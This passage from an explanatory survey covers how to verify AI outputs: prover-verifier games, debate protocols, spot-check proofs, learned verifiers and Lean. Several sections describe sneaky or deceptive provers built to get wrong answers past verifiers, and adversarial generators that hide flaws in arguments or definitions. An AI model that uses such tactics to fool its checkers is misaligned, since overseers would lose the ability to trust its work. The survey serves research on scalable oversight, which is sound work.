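In terms of the gap γ − F(γ, N), these experiments report the budget N needed for a search to succeed, rather than the success rate F at a fixed budget. A rising N is good evidence that the verifier has improved, but a user can't infer from it what share of wrong answers the verifier would accept.

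An attack may fail because the verifier is sound or because the attacker is weak. These failures are some evidence of soundness, because the same kinds of attack had broken the verifier's initial version within the same budget. Still, a longer run might have succeeded. And when the researchers trained verifiers only on solutions from score-seeking provers, later rounds resisted the other two attacks better in some cases but not all. They describe their tests as far from complete and say there is no simple way to check a verifier against every prover in the family.

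The relative size of the two models also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a copy of a model may be a poor choice for checking that model's work.

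### Subtler mistakes and hurried human checkers

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see in later rounds. One high-scoring solution from the initial round contains the errors 45 + 90 = 110 and 3 × 60 = 150. A solution from round 3 correctly calculates that there are 1,150 square feet to paint. Each gallon covers 400 square feet, but the solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and every later step is consistent with that.

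To test whether people could follow the solutions, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. Over about 16,000 judgments, the contractors were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds than on those from earlier ones. When the researchers trained a prover only to be correct, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate.

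The evidence on sneaky solutions, which bears on soundness, is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. They labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue may have caused part of the fall, or practice may have hidden part of it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The sneaky prover was also trained against a small model rather than people. A prover trained against the contractors might have fooled them more often, since the chatbots that Wen and colleagues trained on human judgments became better at fooling people.

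### The accuracy given up for checkability

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

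Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the right answer and must argue for a different one. Completeness here means only that the verifier accepts whenever the faithful translator's answer is correct, so a system that fails some problems can still be complete. Kim and Lee prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and both soundness and completeness hold.

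Kim and Lee tested this on grade-school mathematics with two small, older models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the faithful translator 56.9%, and their version of the original game only 22.3%. That is a much larger loss of accuracy than in the 2024 experiment, and they say it may be partly because their prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

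The accuracy loss almost disappears, but mostly by design, since a translator that copies the solver's answers will be about as accurate as the solver. Whether the translations are easier to check is less clear. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee did no tests with people. The solver was also wrong 43% of the time, and the faithful translator has to write up those answers too. In those cases, the faithful translator in the idealised game has the same aim as the sneaky one, to get a wrong answer accepted.

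### Untrained provers, honest and deceptive

Sedoc and colleagues had language models question each other without any training. In their method, prover-verifier deliberation, the prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, with a usual limit of 12 turns. The answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

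Zhang and colleagues, the same three researchers, later split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. The questions were the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many fields.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Right answers accepted (c) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
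| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA, both verifiers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although this could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised but accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A third pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 as verifier, did little better, since the answers Sonnet accepted were right only 4.3 percentage points more often than the rest. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairing still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. The pairings differed in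 both prover and verifier, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to the verifier.

The provers in these runs defended the answers they had chosen as best, and Sedoc and colleagues warn that a strategic prover could defeat the method. Zhang and colleagues then tested deceptive provers on GPQA by giving Sonnet the right answer and telling it to defend a wrong one to Haiku. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could easily be due to chance.

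Haiku therefore accepted a smaller share of deliberate deceptions than of honest mistakes. One likely reason is that Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including those where Haiku could see the mistake, whereas its honest mistakes came on questions it found hard. Haiku may also share some of the misconceptions behind Sonnet's honest mistakes. There were only 47 honest mistakes, so the true difference could be small. The 9.1% is not an upper limit on what a deceptive prover could achieve, because Sonnet had one dialogue per question and no training against Haiku, while the attackers in the 2024 game had thousands of training steps. Zhang and colleagues also say that two deceptive strategies don't represent every adaptive prover.

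### Wrong answers accepted in debates

In a debate, a second model challenges the prover, and the judge is the verifier. Many debate experiments report mainly the judge's average accuracy. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. These averages don't show whether people rejected more false claims or accepted more true ones.

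*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports false acceptances and false rejections separately. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. For three of the five model pairings, adding the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. It gave no benefit for the other two pairings.

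All five critics were better at verifying answers than at solving the problems, so having that advantage didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped when the critic judged answers better than the judge did alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the share of correct verdicts based on checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

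Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of argument. The critics' errors were mostly failures to object to wrong answers, which fits the earlier point that a judge with a critic is limited by the flaws the critic misses. Nobody told the models to defend answers they thought were wrong, so the lower false acceptance rate applies to honest mistakes.

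Average accuracy can also stay steady while individual judgements change in both directions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 judged claims after hearing either a debate or a single adviser. The adviser changed its judgement from right to wrong in 11.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 3.7%. Final accuracy was about the same with debate as with an adviser, but debate gave better results when the judge had started out right and worse results when it had started out wrong. These figures still don't give f, because a right judgement can mean accepting a true claim or rejecting a false one.

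*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied how 297 human judges responded to manipulated debates, in which one side's case was built to exploit a known cognitive bias. The researchers recorded how often judges chose that side and how often they were right. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the side that exploited the bias, though the evidence for this trend is weak. Judges who said they had experience with debates, or knew the bias in question, did no better.

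## Proved guarantees against every generator

An experiment can show only that the provers tested failed to mislead the verifier. A mathematical proof can cover every prover in a class, including provers that use strategies nobody has thought of. But it needs assumptions about the task, the verifier or a second prover, and these differ a lot between protocols.

### Removing one kind of error completely

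The textbook definition of an interactive proof allows the verifier to reject an honest proof of a true claim, or to accept a false claim, with probability up to 1/3. In *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), Fürer, Goldreich and colleagues proved that every problem with an interactive proof also has one with perfect completeness, where the verifier always accepts an honest proof of a true claim. Perfect soundness, where the verifier never accepts a false claim, is possible only for problems in NP, which have short written certificates and so don't need interaction.

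The result about soundness has a short proof. Suppose a verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover sends and however the verifier's coins land. Then the record of a single accepting conversation, including the coin tosses, proves the claim. Anyone can replay the record and confirm that the verifier would have accepted, so it is a certificate of the kind NP requires, and the prover could have sent it without any interaction.

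To see why perfect completeness requires so little loss of soundness, consider a protocol in which the verifier tosses 100 coins, shows the prover the result and gets one reply. Suppose the prover has a convincing reply to 99.9% of possible results if the claim is true, but to only 0.1% if it is false. In a modified version, the prover first names 11 sets of coins. After the toss, it may turn over the coins in any one of these sets and reply to the new result instead.

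If the patterns are random and the claim is true, the chance that all 11 fail to give the prover a good reply to a given toss is 1 in 10^33. There are only about 1.3 × 10^30 possible tosses, so some choice of 11 patterns gives the prover a good reply to every toss. An honest prover with enough computing power to find these patterns never fails. A cheating prover gets 11 chances instead of one, which raises the soundness error from 0.1% to at most 1.1%, but repeating the protocol lowers it again.

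### What a small soundness error buys

Interactive proofs that allow a soundness error, however small, can cover every problem in PSPACE, not just those in NP. This is Shamir's theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

The central idea appears in a simpler protocol called sumcheck. A prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its 100 variables to 0 or 1. That is about 10^30 values, too many for the verifier to add up. Suppose no variable has an exponent above 3 and all arithmetic is modulo a prime p of about 2 × 10^18.

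1. The prover sends a polynomial g in the first variable alone, and claims that it is the sum over the other 99 variables.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total.
3. She picks a random number r below p. The prover now has to show that g(r) is the correct sum over the other 99 variables when the first one equals r.
4. They continue in the same way with the other variables. After 100 rounds, every variable has a value, and she evaluates the original polynomial once herself.

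If the claimed total is false, the prover can pass the check in step 2 only with a false g. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree in at most three places, so a false g matches the true polynomial at r with probability at most 3/p. Over all 100 rounds, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 300/p, or about 1.5 × 10^−16, while an honest one always succeeds. Perfect soundness would require the verifier to rule out the few values of r where a false g matches, and nobody knows how to do that without computing something close to the full sum.

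### When the computation depends on human judgement

In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at random numbers, not only at 0 and 1, which she can do if she has a formula for it. But checking an AI system's work often depends on human judgements, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, and nobody has a formula for that judgement that accepts arbitrary numbers in place of the clause.

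Complexity theorists model such a source of answers as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can see inside. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general when the computation can consult an oracle.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no interactive protocol can check every computation that queries an oracle with much less work than it takes to carry out the computation. The result holds even if the verifier only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*). *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the problem is computations whose output depends on every oracle answer.

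For example, suppose a contract is acceptable only if experts approve all of its 1,000 clauses, and their verdict on one clause doesn't help predict their verdicts on the others. If one clause is bad and the verifier asks the experts about 50 random clauses, she misses the bad one 95% of the time. The prover's explanations don't help, because it can claim that the experts would approve the bad clause as easily as it can claim that they would approve a good one.

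AI oversight protocols therefore need another assumption, such as an honest opponent for the prover or a computation that tolerates some wrong answers.

### Debate with an honest opponent

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have prover A defend a claim and prover B oppose it. The definitions of completeness and soundness change accordingly:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest A gets it accepted with probability at least c, whatever B does.
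- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, an honest B ensures that the verifier accepts it with probability at most s, whatever A does.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power, while the honest side needs only polynomial time.

In the simplest case, A writes out its argument in steps that a person could judge, B points to a wrong step, and the verifier asks a person about that step. If the full computation takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest provers need time on the order of T log T, and the verifier needs time on the order of S log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation gets. For the contract with 1,000 clauses, B reads all of them and the experts judge only the one B disputes.

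The experts then only have to confirm a reported flaw. An honest B finds a flaw whenever there is one, so the theorem in effect sets d, the critic's chance of finding a flaw, to 1 in the earlier formula for a reviewer with a critic, f = 1 − d·v. Real critics, like those in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, sometimes fail to object to wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model. But training can reward one model, B, for exposing the mistakes of the other, A, so B doesn't need to value honesty for its own sake. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The assumption also matters after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to stop consulting people then and trust A's output unless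 B objects.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. In another form of debate, A breaks its claim into subclaims, B picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. But B may be able to detect that the claim is false without being able to identify which subclaim to dispute.

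Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both provers know from a fast test that the number isn't prime. A then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these subclaims is false, but to find out which, B would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If B guesses, it will probably dispute a true subclaim and lose. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up by accident in debate experiments.

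In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address this problem by making the second model an estimator, which assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, and is negative if the prover got the direction wrong.

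Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give the original claim a probability of zero, because its estimates can account for exactly one being false. Treating the subclaims as independent would instead give the original claim 35%. Hiding the flaw earns the prover very little, because it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point.

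The guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing the conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims being true, ρ is 10, because a single error overturns it.

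If the argument has d levels of subclaims and the prover knows all the answers, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For soundness, the theorem shows that for every prover in a given class there is an estimator that keeps its average reward to at most

P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. This bound holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable.

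This is weaker than the usual kind of soundness because it averages over questions. A prover that is right on 99% of questions and lies on the rest could still earn about 99% of the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. Training on this reward favours a prover that is right more often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the verifier will reject any particular lie. That may be good enough when the stakes are low, but not when a single lie could lead to a catastrophe.

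The estimator may also need a great deal of computation. For the reward to reveal that 1% of answers are wrong, η has to be below 0.01/ρ^(d+1), and the upper bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η². With ρ = 2 and ten levels, that factor alone is about 40 billion. The bound also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, which multiplies it by about another billion when q is ten. This is an upper bound, so a better construction might need much less. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists whether one exists as an open problem.

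An honest prover can lose if it has no stable way to argue for a true claim, so the protocol gives up some completeness for soundness. UK AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, misinterpreting the question at the start could ruin everything that follows. The agenda also names systematic human error as a major problem. All these protocols treat people's answers as the standard of correctness, so none of them corrects a mistake that the human judges share.

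The original version of the main theorem had an error caused by the definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

### One prover and spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid the need for an honest opponent by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To defend a wrong output, a prover has to falsify more than that fraction, so spot checks are likely to catch it. If ε is 5%, 90 random checks miss all the false answers at most 1% of the time. In the earlier scheduling example, an adversarial generator could defeat spot checks by leaving a single conflict. Robustness rules this out because a single false answer can't change the output.

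In outline, the prover commits to a list of the computation's questions and the oracle's answers, then uses a standard interactive proof to show that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier asks the oracle a few of the questions herself. The difficult part is making sure the prover listed the right questions, since later questions can depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues handle this by having the prover send checksums, short summaries that stop it from changing the list afterwards.

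Some versions of this protocol are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work then grows with the size of the computation. In the most efficient version, the verifier consults the oracle about 1/ε times and does little else, but soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also describe a protocol that needs only one question if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, since the verifier can then use methods like sumcheck. This protocol can work with a database, which can be converted into such a polynomial, but not with human judgement.

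Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human errors but doesn't help if one question decides the outcome. Suppose 1,000 questions go to 100 people each. To change one decisive answer, the prover must falsify just over 50 of the 100,000 judgements, or about 0.05%. The verifier would need roughly 2,000 spot checks to have a good chance of noticing, which is more than the number of questions.

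Rewinding reduces the work needed to check a robust computation. When a verifier asks about several parts of a long message, a cheating prover can adapt each reply to earlier questions. In the protocol by Guan and colleagues, the prover computes the message without sending it, and the verifier rewinds the prover to that point before each question, so no reply can depend on the other questions. The verifier always accepts a correct output from an honest prover, and accepts an incorrect output from a cheating prover with probability at most 1/3 per run, even if that prover has unlimited computing power. After a one-time setup, the verifier's work depends on ε and the lengths of the input and output, but hardly at all on the size of the computation.

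Guan and colleagues tested this on computations that consulted an image classifier between 256 and 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 of these consultations. Checking was faster than running the computation directly when the computation used more than about seven million consultations, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. The classifier read handwritten digits, so the test is better evidence of how much work checking takes than of how well people's judgements would fit the model.

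In a third approach, from Chiesa and colleagues, the oracle digitally signs each answer so that a prover can't invent one. A laboratory could sign its test results this way. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this makes quick checking possible for every computation, robust or not. But it saves only the verifier's time, because the signer still has to answer every query in the computation, and in human oversight those answers often take the most work.

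The protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Who has to be honest | Oracle answers the verifier needs | When an honest prover succeeds | Which provers soundness covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent, if the claim is false | A constant number | It can write out a checkable argument | All |
| Prover-estimator debate | The estimator, if the prover lies | One | It knows the answers and has a stable argument | A limited class, on average over questions |
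| Single prover | Nobody | About 1/ε in the cheapest version | The computation is ε-robust | All, or only polynomial-time ones in the cheapest version |
| Rewindable prover | Nobody | About 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors | The computation is ε-robust | All that the verifier can rewind |
| Signed answers | The signer | Few, but the signer answers every question | It has the signed answers | Polynomial-time ones |

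### Learning a verifier that no proof can fool

In these protocols, the verifier follows fixed rules, but many verifiers of AI outputs are trained models. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how much data it takes to learn a sound verifier. Each verifier reads a solution step by step and either accepts it or marks the first faulty step. The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and uses examples to choose among them.

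If the goal is only to be right on average, few examples are enough. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs at most

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labelled solutions. With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 5%, that is 337. A candidate with an error rate above 5% has at least a 5% chance of getting each example wrong, so 337 examples will probably rule out every such candidate. But the guarantee covers only solutions from the same source as the examples. If a generator changes its solution after a rejection, the new solution comes from a different source, and the verifier's own feedback is what caused the change.

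Balcan and colleagues also consider a verifier that accepts no faulty solutions on most problems. If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, |H|, rather than its logarithm. In a worst-case example with a million candidates, the possible solutions fall into a million groups, one of which is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different group. A correct solution rules out only the candidate that rejects its group. Even after 250,000 examples, a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions has at least a one in three chance of also accepting faulty ones.

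The learner can still guarantee soundness by accepting a solution only if every remaining candidate verifier accepts it. The perfect verifier is always among these candidates, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution. With too few examples, though, this rule rejects nearly every solution.

The number of examples falls back to 337 if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them. The learner can then treat any other solution as wrong, which gives it plenty of faulty examples to learn from. This suits a puzzle with a single solution, but a mathematical proof can take countless forms, and a verifier trained this way would reject correct proofs it hadn't seen.

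### Allowing a few false acceptances

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that judges solutions chosen one at a time by an adversary. The verifier learns the correct verdict after each decision, and it tries to make few mistakes overall while keeping false acceptances within a budget.

Suppose a team uses 100 software packages and knows that exactly one is compromised, so there are 100 candidate verifiers, each rejecting a different package. With a budget of zero wrong acceptances, the verifier has to reject every package until it has learned that the package is safe. In the worst case, it wrongly rejects 99 packages before it can identify the compromised one. With a budget of one, it can accept every package until it has wrongly accepted the compromised one, and that is its only mistake because it then knows which package to reject.

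Other sets of candidates also benefit from a small budget, though usually less. For any set of a million candidates, the paper's upper bound is 999,999 mistakes with a budget of zero, 1,413 with a budget of one and 181 with a budget of two. A verifier that treats both kinds of mistake alike can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the verifier makes at most 19 mistakes.

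Whether avoiding 99 false rejections is worth one false acceptance depends on what the compromised package could do. The bounds also assume that someone reveals after each verdict whether it was correct, which overseers can't do for outputs nobody knows how to judge.

A verifier's false rejections can lead to false acceptances later. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that introduces a hidden flaw mainly after the verifier has wrongly rejected a correct step. A verifier that learns by watching a perfect verifier will almost never see this flaw, because the perfect verifier never makes the mistake that triggers it. Training the verifier on conversations it has taken part in avoids the problem.

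A good verifier can make even a weak generator reliable. If a generator gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. But if a verifier checks each step without error and the generator retries each rejected step, it needs about 40 attempts at individual steps on average.

### Models that prove their own answers

Developers can start with a sound verifier and train the generator to satisfy it, instead of learning the verifier. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues did this with Self-Proving Models, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that it is correct. Chen and colleagues note that soundness has its usual meaning here, but completeness holds only on average over a distribution of inputs.

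For example, suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It can prove this by pointing out that 18 divides both numbers and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 18 and can't be larger. If the model had answered 9, it could have shown that 9 divides both numbers, but no whole-number multiples of 252 and 198 add up to 9. The verifier would therefore reject every attempted proof of that answer, whatever model produced it.

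If the model gives a correct answer with a valid proof for 95% of typical inputs, the user gets a reliable answer for those inputs and a rejection for the rest. On unusual inputs, the model may fail much more often, but the verifier still won't accept a wrong answer. Training therefore affects only how often the model is useful. The drawback is that the task needs a sound verifier, which exists for computing greatest common divisors but not for most research questions.

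### Proof assistants and what the statement means

For written mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean come close to a verifier that no generator can fool. A small core program checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. If that program has no bugs and its axioms are consistent, no generator can prove a statement that doesn't follow from them. A generator could add its own axiom, but Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so a user who checks the list will notice.

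Getting correct work accepted is harder, because someone has to translate the whole argument into Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Readers have to check the arguments for those results themselves or rely on people and models that can miss flaws.

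A reader of a Lean proof still has to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the Lean version leaves out "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will accept a very short refutation. Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem, because any conclusion can be proved from them. Lean's conventions can also surprise a newcomer. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0.

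The theory of debate has the same limitation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised their main theorem for uncertain human judgements in Lean, which gives strong evidence that it follows from their definitions. Formalising the first version of the prover-estimator theorem would probably have exposed its error. But the formalised theorem models each human answer as an independent random draw. Lean can't check whether this is true of real judges, and the answers of judges who share a bias would not be independent.

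A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a reader can check it with much less work. But the statement depends on definitions that may be long, and an adversarial generator that writes both can put a flaw in the definitions. Someone other than the generator should therefore write the statement and definitions, or check them carefully, before the search for a proof begins.
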